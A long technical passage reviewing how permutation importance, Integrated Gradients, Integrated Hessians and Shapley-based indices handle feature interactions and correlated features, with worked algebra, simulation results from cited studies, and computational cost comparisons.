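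Simulations agree with the algebra. Gregorutti and colleagues generated 500 datasets of 1,000 rows each and calculated the scores with random forests. For sums of independent single-feature effects, the joint score matched the total of the single scores. In another experiment they added products of neighbouring features, and the two no longer matched. For that experiment, with 16 features and a perfect model, the formula gives a joint score of 64 and a total of 96 for the single scores.

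The test depends on squared error. If the loss is absolute error and the model predicts perfectly, the single scores for $x_1 + x_2$ are about 1.13 each and the joint score is about 1.60, so the gap is 0.66 even though there is no interaction. For $x_1x_2$ the gap is 0.80. Absolute error grows more slowly than the variance, so the second shuffle adds less than the first even when the effects are additive. The gap isn't guaranteed to be zero under AUC or accuracy either, so the forum's formula is better for finding candidate interactions than for proving them.

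Correlated features cause a worse problem. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of $-0.5$, their sum has a variance of 1, so the joint score for $x_1 + x_2$ falls from 4 to 2 while the single scores stay at 2. The product gives the same scores when its features are independent, so the test would detect an interaction in the sum that does not exist.

Correlation can also conceal a real interaction. Take

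$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt{0.8}\,x_1x_2$$

with a correlation of $+0.5$. Each feature scores 4 and the joint score is 8, so the gap is zero. The interaction pushes the gap up and the overlap between the main effects pushes it down by the same amount.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, found the same cancellation in a different measure, the share of the label's variance that the best possible predictor can explain. With $\sqrt{6}$ in place of $\sqrt{0.8}$, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it, just as in a plain sum of two independent features. They prove that the gap between the variance two features explain together and the sum of what each explains alone equals the variance of the interaction minus a term for the dependence between the main effects. A zero gap therefore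 rules out an interaction only if the features are independent or someone has estimated the dependence term separately.

### What the single score measures when features depend on each other

Most real features are correlated, and then the single score is no longer twice the total Sobol index. Bénard and colleagues worked out what it becomes. They prove that for a random forest trained on more and more data, under technical conditions that make the forest converge to the true function, Breiman's score approaches the sum of three non-negative terms:

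$$\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{-j})\big]}_{A} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X')\mid X_{-j})\big]}_{B} + \underbrace{E\big[\big(E[f(X)\mid X_{-j}] - E[f(X')\mid X_{-j}]\big)^2\big]}_{C}.$$

$A$ is the unnormalised total Sobol index again, the extra error from predicting as well as possible without the feature. If other features carry the same information, $A$ is small. $B$ is the same calculation with feature $j$ drawn independently of the others, so it stays large even when the feature is redundant. $C$ measures how far the shuffle shifts the average prediction, given the values of the other features. With independent features, $B$ equals $A$ and $C$ is zero, which recovers the factor of 2.

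Bénard and colleagues point out that $A$ is the right quantity for someone who wants a small set of features that predicts well. Someone who wants to rank all the influential features may prefer a score that doesn't penalise redundancy. For models without interactions, the sum of the three terms is such a score, and it equals $2B$. Bénard and colleagues see no clear meaning in $C$.

Interactions make $C$ worse. For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the terms for $x_1 + x_2$ are $1-\rho^2$, $1$ and $\rho^2$, which add up to $2$. For $x_1x_2$ they are $1-\rho^2$, $1$ and $3\rho^2$, which add up to $2 + 2\rho^2$.

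| Correlation | Extra error from dropping $x_1$ (either model) | Score of $x_1$ in $x_1 + x_2$ | Score of $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2 | 3.62 |

As the correlation increases, a feature in the product becomes less necessary, but its score rises. $C$ is larger than $A$ and $B$ combined when the correlation is above about 0.71.

This can reverse a ranking. Bénard and colleagues simulated 3,000 rows with five normal features. The label was $1.5\,x_1x_2$ when $x_3$ was positive and $x_4x_5$ when it was negative, plus some noise. The correlation was 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.6 between $x_4$ and $x_5$. Dropping $x_1$ would lose 7% of the label's variance, and dropping $x_4$ would lose 10%. But a forest of 300 trees gave them permutation scores of 0.24 and 0.10 (on a scale where independent features would score their total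 Sobol index). With unlimited data, the scores would approach 0.64 and 0.21. That would put $x_1$ above $x_3$, which would score 0.47 even though dropping it would lose by far the most variance. The forest's scores were lower than these limits, partly because shuffling correlated features creates rows unlike any in the training data. A replacement score that Bénard and colleagues designed to estimate $A$ alone put the features in the right order.

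Some complaints about interactions are actually about correlation. *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records* bases its complaint on the fact that predictors may naturally vary together. Its example has two correlated features but no interaction. The model gives one feature a weight of zero, so permutation importance rates that feature as unimportant. This is true of the model but may mislead someone who wants to know about the disease.

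### A model that never learned the interaction

All the results so far assume that the model has learned the true function. Suppose instead that the true function is $f$ and the model computes something else, $g$. With independent features and squared error, the same algebra gives

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\sum_{S\ni j}\mathrm{Cov}(f_S, g_S).$$

Each piece now counts according to how closely the model's version of it follows the true one. If the truth is $x_1x_2$ and the model has learned only $0.5\,x_1x_2$, each feature scores 1 instead of 2. If the model is a linear regression, its best fit to $x_1x_2$ is a constant, so both features score zero, and the joint-shuffling test also gives zero. Shuffling can't reveal an interaction that the model doesn't use, so a low score on a poorly fitting model is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

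The choice of loss can have the same effect even when the model is as good as possible. Ewald and colleagues construct a label whose average depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so the ideal model ignores the second feature, which then scores zero.

Decision trees are particularly likely to miss pure interactions. At each step, a tree chooses the split that best separates the classes. In exclusive-or, splitting on either feature leaves both halves evenly mixed, so neither feature looks better than a column of noise. But after a split on feature 1, a split on feature 2 would classify every row correctly. A tree with two features will probably find this pair of splits by chance, but a tree with a hundred may split on many useless columns first.

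In *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) used simulated genetic data to test how much this matters. They say that a forest captures an interaction if its importance scores pick out the features involved, and detects it if the scores show that those features interact. The distinction was overdue, since *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter to a journal's editor, had already criticized writers on random forests for using the word "interaction" inconsistently or without defining it.

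Each simulated dataset had 1,000 people, roughly half of them with a disease, and 100 SNPs, which are places in the genome where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. Two SNPs formed the pair of interest, five others had main effects only, and the other 93 had no effect. Wright and colleagues varied the strength of the effects, how common the rarer letter was, and how many SNPs each tree could consider at a split. They used five patterns for the pair, from an interaction with no separate effects to separate effects with no interaction, which brought the total to 160 settings. They applied five importance measures to each setting, with 100 repetitions and 500 trees per forest.

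With moderate effects, permutation importance seldom ranked both SNPs of the pair near the top, except in the pattern where each had a separate effect and the interaction added to it. In the same setting, Gini importance, which adds up how much a feature's splits separate the classes during training, put both SNPs in the top seven almost every time. Both measures ranked the pair higher when it had only separate effects than when it had only an interaction. Permutation importance did considerably better when the interaction was stronger. When the five unrelated SNPs had stronger effects, it very rarely ranked both SNPs of the pair near the top, except in the pattern where the interaction added to separate effects.

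The test was easier than the label "interaction only" suggests, and easier than an exclusive-or interaction would have been. In one such setting, a person's risk was 35% unless they carried the rarer letter at both SNPs, and rose to 72% for people with two copies at each. The rarer letter made up 40% of all copies. If the copies occur independently, the average risk for people with zero, one or two copies at the first SNP is about 35%, 42% and 50%. So each SNP in the pair had a sizeable main effect on average risk, which a tree could find with its first split.

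Random forests were worse at detecting interactions than at capturing them. Wright and colleagues ranked pairs of SNPs with three pairwise measures, leaving out the noise SNPs to save time. The measures seldom ranked the true pair first, even though there were only 20 other pairs. With moderate effects, all three ranked the pair higher when its SNPs had only main effects than when they had only an interaction.

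Pairwise permutation importance favours pairs with strong main effects because it is the joint score with nothing subtracted. That score is 4 for $x_1 + x_2$ and only 2 for $x_1x_2$. The measure that performed best overall subtracts the joint score from the sum of the two single scores, though it randomises the path a row takes through the tree instead of shuffling columns. When the interaction was stronger, it usually found the pair that had only an interaction and seldom flagged the pair that had none, but it failed when the unrelated SNPs had strong effects.

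Other genetic simulations suggest that whether forests outperform single-SNP tests depends on the number of features. *Screening large-scale association study data* (2004) found that with hundreds to thousands of SNPs and unknown interactions, forest importance could rank the true disease SNPs much better than tests of one SNP at a time. *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* (2012) found that this advantage disappears as SNPs are added. The chance of finding a SNP fell faster for interacting SNPs than for the rest, and in high-dimensional data the forests reliably identified only SNPs with some main effect.

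## Do the scores find interacting features in practice?

No score can find an interaction that the model never learned. To test the scores separately from model training, Raskutti and colleagues gave most methods the exact formula behind the data. They built ten artificial mechanisms, each with 18 features. Six features follow a designed pattern and the other twelve are independent noise. In one mechanism, the response is three times the sum $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6$, with independent standard normal features, so no feature has a main effect. Another multiplies only the signs of the features in each pair, which makes every pair an exclusive-or. For each mechanism, they generated seven datasets at each of three sizes (50, 500 and 5,000 rows) and calculated the share of each method's total importance that went to irrelevant features.

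Integrated Gradients (IG) and permutation importance did well on both mechanisms. Correlation with the response did badly, as did the lasso, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which retrains the model without each feature in turn and records the rise in error, can detect interactions in principle. It failed here because the boosted decision trees that Raskutti and colleagues used for it did not estimate the interactions accurately enough. MinShap, a recent relative of SHAP, scores each feature by the smallest contribution it makes to any subset of the others. A feature in these mechanisms contributes nothing without its partner, so MinShap gave every feature a score of zero, which is the failure people accuse IG and permutation importance of.

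The simulations are part of a framework that Raskutti and colleagues call null importance. Under this framework, an analyst should define what makes a feature irrelevant before choosing a method. Each feature of an exclusive-or is irrelevant in one sense, because the label is independent of it, but relevant in four others: it adds information to what the other features provide, dropping it raises the lowest achievable error, the function depends on it, and intervening on it changes the outcome. A correlation of zero therefore correctly indicates that the feature doesn't predict the label by itself, but it is a poor guide for an engineer deciding which columns to keep.

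Still, this was an easy test for IG and permutation importance. The true formula ignores the noise features, so both methods must give them exactly zero. The share of importance on noise is then zero as long as any of the other six features gets a non-zero score. Even a score computed from partial dependence, which tracks how the average prediction changes with one feature, did as well as IG in the simulations, although Raskutti and colleagues point out that partial dependence is flat for a product whose other factor averages zero. This is probably because the factor's sample average is never exactly zero, so the features in the product get small non-zero scores, which are enough to make the noise share zero.

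The algebra is better evidence. For the mechanism with products, it gives each of the six features a permutation score of 18 under squared error and an average absolute IG score of about 0.95 with a zero baseline. The exclusive-or mechanism is harder for IG. A function of signs is flat except for jumps, which ordinary neural networks don't have, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. IG can give the features non-zero scores only by approximating the gradient in a way that picks up the jumps, such as comparing outputs a small step apart.

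In practice nobody knows the true formula, so the important test is how the scores perform on trained networks. When a score from a trained network ranks noise above an interacting feature, there are three possible causes. The network may never have learned the interaction. The network may have learned it, but the score may fail to reflect it. Or the ranking may be accurate for the network but disagree with the benchmark's list of relevant features, because that list describes the data.

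### Networks that never learned the interaction

In *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) ran a test on artificial datasets of 1,000 rows. In their exclusive-or dataset, a row is positive when one of two features is above 0.5 and the other is below it. In their ring dataset, a row is positive when the two features, plotted as a point, land inside a ring. Two harder datasets combine these rules, and one of them adds a noisy sum of two more features. Half the rows are positive in every dataset, so class imbalance doesn't affect the results.

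They then added irrelevant features until the widest tables had 2,048 columns. On each table they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units and averaged the absolute IG scores over rows the network had not seen. The metric is the percentage of a dataset's relevant features that appear in the top k of the ranking, where k is the number of relevant features (two, four or six).

The permutation scores came from Captum, a software library. Captum's version normally measures how much each output changes after the shuffle instead of how much the error rises.

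| Dataset | IG | Permutation (Captum) | Random forest | LassoNet | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 24.2 | 25.8 | 100.0 | 34.8 | 18 |
| Exclusive-or | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 81.8 | 18 |
| Ring + exclusive-or | 35.4 | 32.9 | 88.8 | 44.6 | 20 |
| Ring + exclusive-or + sum | 55.3 | 55.6 | 85.3 | 64.2 | 25 |

These are averages over all table widths. The random forest column uses Gini importance, and LassoNet is a network that drops inputs during training. The last column is the average a random order would achieve, which is well above zero because the narrowest tables contain only relevant features.

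IG barely beat a random order on the ring. But with more than 32 columns, the networks' own predictions on the ring were close to guessing, so IG had little to explain. Passemiers and colleagues applied eight other attribution methods to the same networks, including plain gradients and sampled Shapley values. All ten methods scored between 23.5 and 26.5 on the ring and between 52.3 and 54.5 on exclusive-or. If IG's formula were missing the interaction, IG should have scored worse than methods that work quite differently.

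IG's average of 53% on the exclusive-or data is also roughly what one would expect if it succeeded whenever the network did. Most methods deteriorated sharply at 128 columns, and a method that found both features in every table with up to 64 columns and guessed on larger ones would average 55%. LassoNet, whose training procedure searches for the best number of inputs to keep, still found both features in tables with up to 512 columns.

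Each ring feature carries information about the label by itself, since points near the edge of the square are distributed differently in the two classes. Mutual information, which looks at one feature at a time, found both ring features easily. The networks missed features that have effects of their own, so the scores' inability to handle interactions cannot explain the ring result.

Networks fail at a rule as simple as exclusive-or because they have trouble finding the right weights. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) notes that one hidden layer of ReLU units can model the rule very well if the layer is large enough. In the widest tables, each network trained on about 670 rows with 2,046 irrelevant features. By chance alone, the irrelevant feature most correlated with the label would have a correlation of about 0.14, while the expected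 correlation for each exclusive-or feature is zero. Fitting noise reduces the training error right away, but using one exclusive-or feature doesn't reduce it until the network also uses the other.

In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, the journal version of the benchmark, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) also blame the optimisation of the weights rather than the design of the network. They report that different models find whichever features are easiest for them. In the dataset with all three rules, networks tended to find the exclusive-or features, forests the ring features, and most models the features in the sum. According to the 2023 version, when simple additive effects and entangled ones occur together, only the additive ones can be detected unless there are many rows per feature. In the genetic simulations by Wright and colleagues, strong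 main effects elsewhere similarly crowded out the interacting pair.

The journal version adds 11 real datasets. Nobody knows for certain which features matter in these, so Passemiers and colleagues kept the top features from each ranking and checked how well a random forest predicted from them. The differences between methods were small on most datasets. Random forest importance had the best average rank, but this is weaker evidence in its favor because the test also used a random forest. A selection method called mRMR, which came second on the artificial data, ranked near the bottom on the real data. So a method's rank on ring and exclusive-or problems is a poor guide to its rank on ordinary data, where many features are relevant and most have some effect of their own.

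In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022) provide cleaner evidence that learning matters, because they applied the same score to several kinds of network. They took features from four real datasets, such as gene measurements from cancer patients, and simulated a treatment and its outcome. Some features interacted with the treatment by changing how well it worked, while others affected the outcome equally with or without it. The networks predicted the treatment's effect for each person, and the metric was the share of absolute IG scores assigned to the features that truly changed the effect.

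One design, the S-learner, feeds the treatment into a single network as an ordinary input. The other designs either have separate components for treated and untreated people or model the treatment's effect directly. In all four datasets, IG assigned substantially less importance to the right features for the S-learner than for the other designs. IG was the same throughout, so the difference came from the networks. Crabbé and colleagues think the S-learner did worse because it has to learn interactions with the treatment input from the data alone.

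### Scores that hide what the network learned

We can blame a score for a poor result only after comparing it with other scores on the same network. Crabbé and colleagues repeated two of their experiments with several scores. SHAP and IG gave nearly identical results. Feature ablation, which replaces a feature with its baseline value, was slightly worse, and feature permutation was clearly worse.

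The gap also appeared when the treatment's effect was a plain weighted sum of features, so it is not clear evidence that permutation misses interactions. The set-up removes the interaction with the treatment before scoring. For example, if the outcome is the treatment (0 or 1) multiplied by age, the predicted outcome with treatment minus the predicted outcome without it is age, which is a main effect. Crabbé and colleagues do not explain why permutation did worse.

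Their permutation score also differs from the standard one because it is calculated separately for each prediction, from changes in the output. Standard permutation importance would need each person's true treatment effect as the label, which nobody can observe outside a simulation because a person either receives the treatment or doesn't. The result is a reason to avoid permutation for explaining individual predictions, but it provides little evidence about the global score.

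IG also has a weakness that can appear even when features don't interact. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, studied why leading methods often rank different features highest for the same prediction. They generated data in which the response is a sum of single-feature effects plus noise, trained networks on it, and compared the scores with the true effects over 1,000 test rows. With the average input as the baseline, IG's scores for a feature were consistently highly correlated with that feature's true effect.

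But IG did worse at sorting features into relevant and irrelevant. This time, ten of the 20 features affected the response, and Koenen and Wright checked which ten had the largest absolute scores in each row. IG and other methods with a single baseline were noticeably worse at this than methods that average over many baselines. Plain gradients, which had been useless for measuring the size of an effect, sorted the features almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

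This happens because an important feature scores close to zero in any row where its value is close to the baseline. For example, suppose a network has learned a weight of 1 for a relevant feature and 0.05 for an irrelevant one, both features are standard normal, and the baseline is zero. The irrelevant feature gets the larger absolute score in about 3% of rows. With ten features of each kind, a row is more likely to contain at least one such mistake. Averaging the absolute scores over the whole dataset before ranking would mostly fix this, since the relevant feature's average is 20 times as large. Koenen and Wright did not test permutation importance, and they leave interactions to future work.

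IG did much worse in Fluri's simulation in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, which also had no explicit interaction terms. The target was a weighted sum of 20 or more features plus noise, passed through an S-shaped curve. Fluri repeated the experiment 100 times with 1,000 rows each and measured how much of the variation in the true weights the scores explained. When features were weakly correlated, IG explained 19%. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network's layers, explained 24%. When Fluri allowed strong correlations, IG's figure fell to 13%.

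Part of the problem was the network, which had only 11 hidden units. With weak correlations, it explained 50% of the variation in new data, while a fit given the form of the true function explained 86%. But the network can't be the only cause, because with strong correlations it explained more of the variation, 61%, and the scores still got worse.

The way Fluri combined the scores probably also hurt the results. He summed signed scores over rows and set the baseline to 1, the average value of the continuous features. If a feature has a linear effect and its baseline is its average, its signed scores add up to about zero whatever its weight.

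None of these studies found that IG missed an interaction a network had learned. This is limited reassurance, because the only one with a pure interaction, Passemiers and colleagues' benchmark, used a favourable baseline. They rescaled every feature to run from −1 to 1 and set the baseline to zero, the centre of the range. In the exclusive-or example, IG gave zero scores at $(1,1)$ when the baseline was in a corner, but not when it was in the centre. Rerunning the benchmark with a corner baseline on the networks that learned the rule would be an easy way to find out how often this matters.

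### Answer keys that describe the data

A benchmark needs a list of the features that a good score should pick out. Researchers usually base this list on how they generated the data, but a network may solve the task differently.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a version of XAI-TRIS, an image benchmark by Clark and colleagues, with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. Every image in the exclusive-or task contains a T-shape near the top left and an L-shape near the bottom right, each with a positive or negative sign. The label is 0 if the signs match and 1 if they differ, so neither sign alone predicts the label. The answer key consists of the pixels that make up the shapes.

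All the pixels in a shape carry the same sign, though. A network could use a few pixels from each shape and ignore the rest. A zero IG score for the rest would then be correct, even though the key marks them as important. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* accounts for this with metrics that put less weight on important pixels that a method leaves out. This makes sense, but it doesn't address the case where the network uses a pixel that the key marks as irrelevant.

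This can happen when an input that looks irrelevant helps the network remove noise from another input. Suppose $z$ is the true label, one input is $x_1 = z + n$, and another is $x_2 = n$, where $n$ is noise independent of $z$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly. But $x_2$ is independent of the label, so a key that lists only inputs statistically related to the label would omit it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

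If $z$ and $n$ both have a variance of 1, the permutation scores under squared error are 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. With a zero baseline, IG gives $x_2$ a score of $-x_2$. Both methods describe the model correctly, but that key would penalize both because, in Raskutti and colleagues' terms, it records whether a feature is relevant by itself rather than whether the function depends on it. The model also has no interaction, so the penalty would not show how the scores handle one.

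Noise features that a network has memorised cause a similar mismatch. Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge that if a network bases its decisions on irrelevant features, any method that explains the network will rank those features highly.

Standard permutation importance is an exception if the analyst calculates it on new rows. Memorised noise then scores about zero, as $z$ does in the badly trained model $x_1 + 5z$. But if the network ignores the two exclusive-or features, they also score zero, so the order among the noise and exclusive-or features is arbitrary.

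In a simulation, researchers can test whether a missed interaction is due to the score or the network by running the same score on both the true formula and the trained network. If the score finds the interacting features in the formula but misses them in the network, an error on new data well above the lowest achievable suggests that the network did not learn the rule. With real data there is no known formula, but an analyst can change the two suspected features in the network's input, first separately and then together. If the output responds but the score is near zero, the score has missed features that the network uses. If the output does not respond, the score is right about the network, and the remedy is more data or a better model.

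## Which methods measure interactions directly, and at what cost?

An analyst who suspects that two features interact can change them separately, then together, and compare the outputs. Without a specific pair in mind, the analyst has to check every pair, and a table with 39 features has 741. Shuffling two columns together gives a score for each pair over a whole dataset. Several other methods score pairs for a single prediction, but their scores differ even for $x_1x_2$.

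### Applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores

The Integrated Gradients (IG) score of feature 1 is itself a function of the input, and if the features interact, it changes when feature 2 changes. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use this to build a method called Integrated Hessians, named after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. First they compute feature $i$'s IG score as a function of the input. Then they apply IG to that function, with the same baseline. Feature $j$'s score in the second round, $\Gamma_{ij}$, is the part of feature $i$'s importance that comes from feature $j$. For two different features,

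$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

Each diagonal entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ has an extra term containing the first derivative. Completeness also holds for the second application of IG, so row $i$ of the matrix sums to feature $i$'s IG score, and the whole matrix sums to $f(x) - f(x')$.

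For $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, the first round gives feature 1 a score of $x_1x_2/2$. This score is also a product, so the second round splits it equally between the two features, and at $(1,1)$ all four matrix entries are 1/4. For the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$, feature 1's score is $x_1/2$, which does not depend on feature 2, so the diagonal entries are 1/2 and the others are 0. IG gave both functions scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but their matrices differ.

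The matrix also shows where a zero IG score comes from. For exclusive-or at $(1,1)$, the diagonal entries are 1/2 and the off-diagonal entries are −1/2, so each row adds up to zero. Janizek and colleagues also use a network that computes exclusive-or as an example, and find the negative interaction at $(1,1)$ but not at $(0,0)$, although IG gives both inputs the same scores.

The diagonal is harder to interpret because a large entry there is not evidence of a main effect. Janizek and colleagues describe a diagonal entry as a feature's main effect once the interactions have been subtracted. But with a zero baseline, half the output of $x_1x_2$ ends up on the diagonal even though the function has no main effects. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, which is also purely an interaction, the two off-diagonal entries together get only about 2% of the output, because IG gives feature 1 a share of 100/101 in each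 round.

Off-diagonal entries can also cancel. For $x_1x_2 - \tfrac98 x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, they are exactly zero, even though the output is −1/8 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing. The function needs some tuning for this to happen, as it does for IG's own zeros outside exclusive-or.

Networks built from ReLU units need an additional step. Such a network consists of flat or sloping straight pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ equals 1 only when two yes/no features are both 1, but its entire interaction sits in the kink between two straight pieces. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth curve called softplus,

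$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big),$$

and do not retrain. A larger $\beta$ follows the ReLU more closely. At $\beta = 10$ the two differ by at most 0.07 per unit. A smaller $\beta$ makes the integral easier to approximate, and Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were generally enough, and often about 50.

Smoothing reveals the interaction but does not determine its size. As the curve sharpens, the pair's share in $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(1,1)$ approaches 0.35, compared with 0.5 in $x_1x_2$, even though the two functions are equal whenever each input is 0 or 1, just as $x_1^{100}x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are.

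To test Integrated Hessians on data with known interactions, Janizek and colleagues drew ten independent normal features and made the label a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions. A three-layer network learned this almost perfectly. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and recorded how quickly the error rose. Integrated Hessians did better than the plain Hessian at the input and two methods that rely on the network's internal structure. They report that it beat every other method on all five kinds of interaction they tried, though in the caption to their main plot they make an exception for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index.

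That index was much slower. With 500 features and 1,000 rows, they estimated that it would take 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples per estimate. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives on small inputs but scaled better with the number of features, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

The applications are more anecdotal. DistilBERT, a small language model, rated "this movie was not bad" positive, while a simpler network rated it negative. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the simpler network, such as between "movie" and "bad". In a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, IG ranked the drug venetoclax first, but its score varied a lot between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a negative interaction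 with another drug, artemisinin, and separate data confirmed that the two work less well together. This is better evidence than the film review because it checks the interaction against data from outside the model.

### Shapley scores for pairs

Methods based on Shapley values need no gradients. Let $v(T)$ be the model's output when the features in the group $T$ have their input values and all others have their baseline values. The mixed difference for features $i$ and $j$ is

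$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

With two features, $T$ can only be empty, and the mixed difference is the four-evaluation test that distinguished the product from the average. With more features, it depends on the values of the other features. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the mixed difference for features 1 and 2 is 0 when feature 3 is at its baseline of 0, and it is 1 when feature 3 is at its input value.

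The Shapley interaction index averages the mixed difference over these contexts. It treats the pair as one artificial feature, puts all the features in a random order, and takes $T$ to be the features that come before the pair (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*). For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ the index is 1. Each feature also keeps its ordinary Shapley value of 0.5, so the three numbers add up to 2 although the output is 1. As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap*, the single-feature scores already account for the whole output, so completeness would require all the interaction scores to add up to zero.

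Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the lack of completeness can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs. With their replacement, the Shapley–Taylor index, the user chooses the largest group size to report. If that size is two, a feature's own score is the change in output when only that feature moves from its baseline value. A pair's score is the mixed difference averaged over random feature orders, where $T$ is the set of features that come before both members of the pair. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the features score 0 and the pair scores 1. For the average of the two features, each feature scores 0.5 and the pair scores 0. Most people would expect these scores, and in both cases they sum to the total change in output from the baseline.

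Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, measures interactions by regression. It fits a sum of single-feature and pair terms to the outputs $v(T)$ for all groups $T$ of features, weighting some group sizes more than others. The fit must be exact at the baseline and at the input. With two features it can be exact for every group, so $x_1x_2$ again gets 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

### How should an interaction be divided?

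The methods also differ when an interaction involves more features than the user asked about. The table uses a zero baseline and an input of all ones, and includes no interactions larger than pairs. For Integrated Hessians, a pair's score is the sum of its two off-diagonal entries.

| Method | $x_1x_2$: each feature | $x_1x_2$: the pair | $x_1x_2x_3$: each feature | $x_1x_2x_3$: each pair | Totals |
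|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 and 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 and 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 and 1 |

No calculation can settle which row is right. For single features, only the Shapley value meets four requirements: scores are linear in the model, features with identical roles score the same, irrelevant features score zero, and the scores sum to the total being attributed. Tsai and colleagues stress that many possible scores for pairs meet the same four requirements, so each index needs a further rule, and people disagree about which rule to use.

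When an interaction involves more features than the largest group reported, the Shapley–Taylor rule divides it among groups of that largest size and gives none of it to smaller groups. Tsai and colleagues complain that this favours the largest groups too much. Their own rule, Faith-Shap, chooses the scores that fit the model most closely. But when groups are limited to pairs, it gives every feature in $x_1x_2x_3$ a negative score, although no feature ever lowers the output. The regression scores the pairs too high, and the negative scores on single features compensate. Both oddities come from representing a three-way interaction with groups of at most two. If the user allows groups of three, both rules give the triple a score of 1 and everything else 0.

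Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, objects instead that existing methods treat the members of an interaction as equal contributors when one of them may dominate. In the paper's example, a language model classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. According to the Shapley interaction index, "confusing" pushed the prediction towards negative whether it was paired with "plot" or "fun".

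Lu therefore proposes asymmetric interactions, with one score from "confusing" to "plot" and another from "plot" to "confusing". To compute each score, Lu takes how much more information the target word gives about the predicted label when the source word is present, averages this over contexts, and subtracts the source word's average interaction with the other words.

The formula does not quite do what its name suggests. It starts from a mixed difference of log probabilities, which is the same in both directions, so all of the asymmetry comes from the subtraction. Two opposite arrows therefore differ only because the two words have different average interactions across the sentence, which doesn't divide the pair's own interaction between them. The formula can't be applied to $x_1x_2$ alone, because its second average needs at least two other features.

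Lu uses the arrows mainly to diagnose bad baselines, and the argument is more convincing there. Replacing "plot" with "practice" in "plot is fun but brief" raised the model's probability of a negative review from 0.03 to 0.51. So a replacement word meant to carry no information can itself affect the prediction, and any score that relies on such replacements will include that effect.

### Pairs are cheap and subsets are not

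Two public datasets of advertising clicks, Avazu and Criteo, have 23 and 39 features. A long prompt to a language model can easily have 1,000 words.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 253 | 1,771 | 8.4 million |
| 39 | 741 | 9,139 | $5.5\times10^{11}$ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | about $10^{301}$ |

Exact Shapley indices for pairs need the model's output for every subset of features, as ordinary Shapley values do. At a thousand evaluations per second, one row with 39 features would take 17 years. Mixed differences in a single context need far fewer evaluations. With all other features at the baseline, 781 evaluations cover every pair: one for the baseline, 39 for the single features and 741 for the pairs. Repeating this with all other features at their input values brings the total to about 1,560, which takes less than two seconds.

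Testing only two contexts misses some interactions. In $x_1x_2x_3(1-x_4)$, with a zero baseline and an input of all ones, features 1 and 2 interact only when feature 3 has its input value and feature 4 has its baseline value. Neither context includes this combination, because one sets both features to their input values and the other sets both to their baseline values.

Asashiba and colleagues describe Friedman's H-statistic, which measures interactions over a whole dataset. It takes the average prediction as a function of two features and calculates the share of its variation that their main effects cannot explain. With independent standard normal features, the squared statistic is 1 for $x_1x_2$ and 0 for $x_1+x_2$. Because it is a share, it can also be 1 for a tiny interaction if neither feature has a main effect. On 1,000 rows, the straightforward calculation takes a million evaluations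 per pair, or 741 million for all pairs of 39 features.

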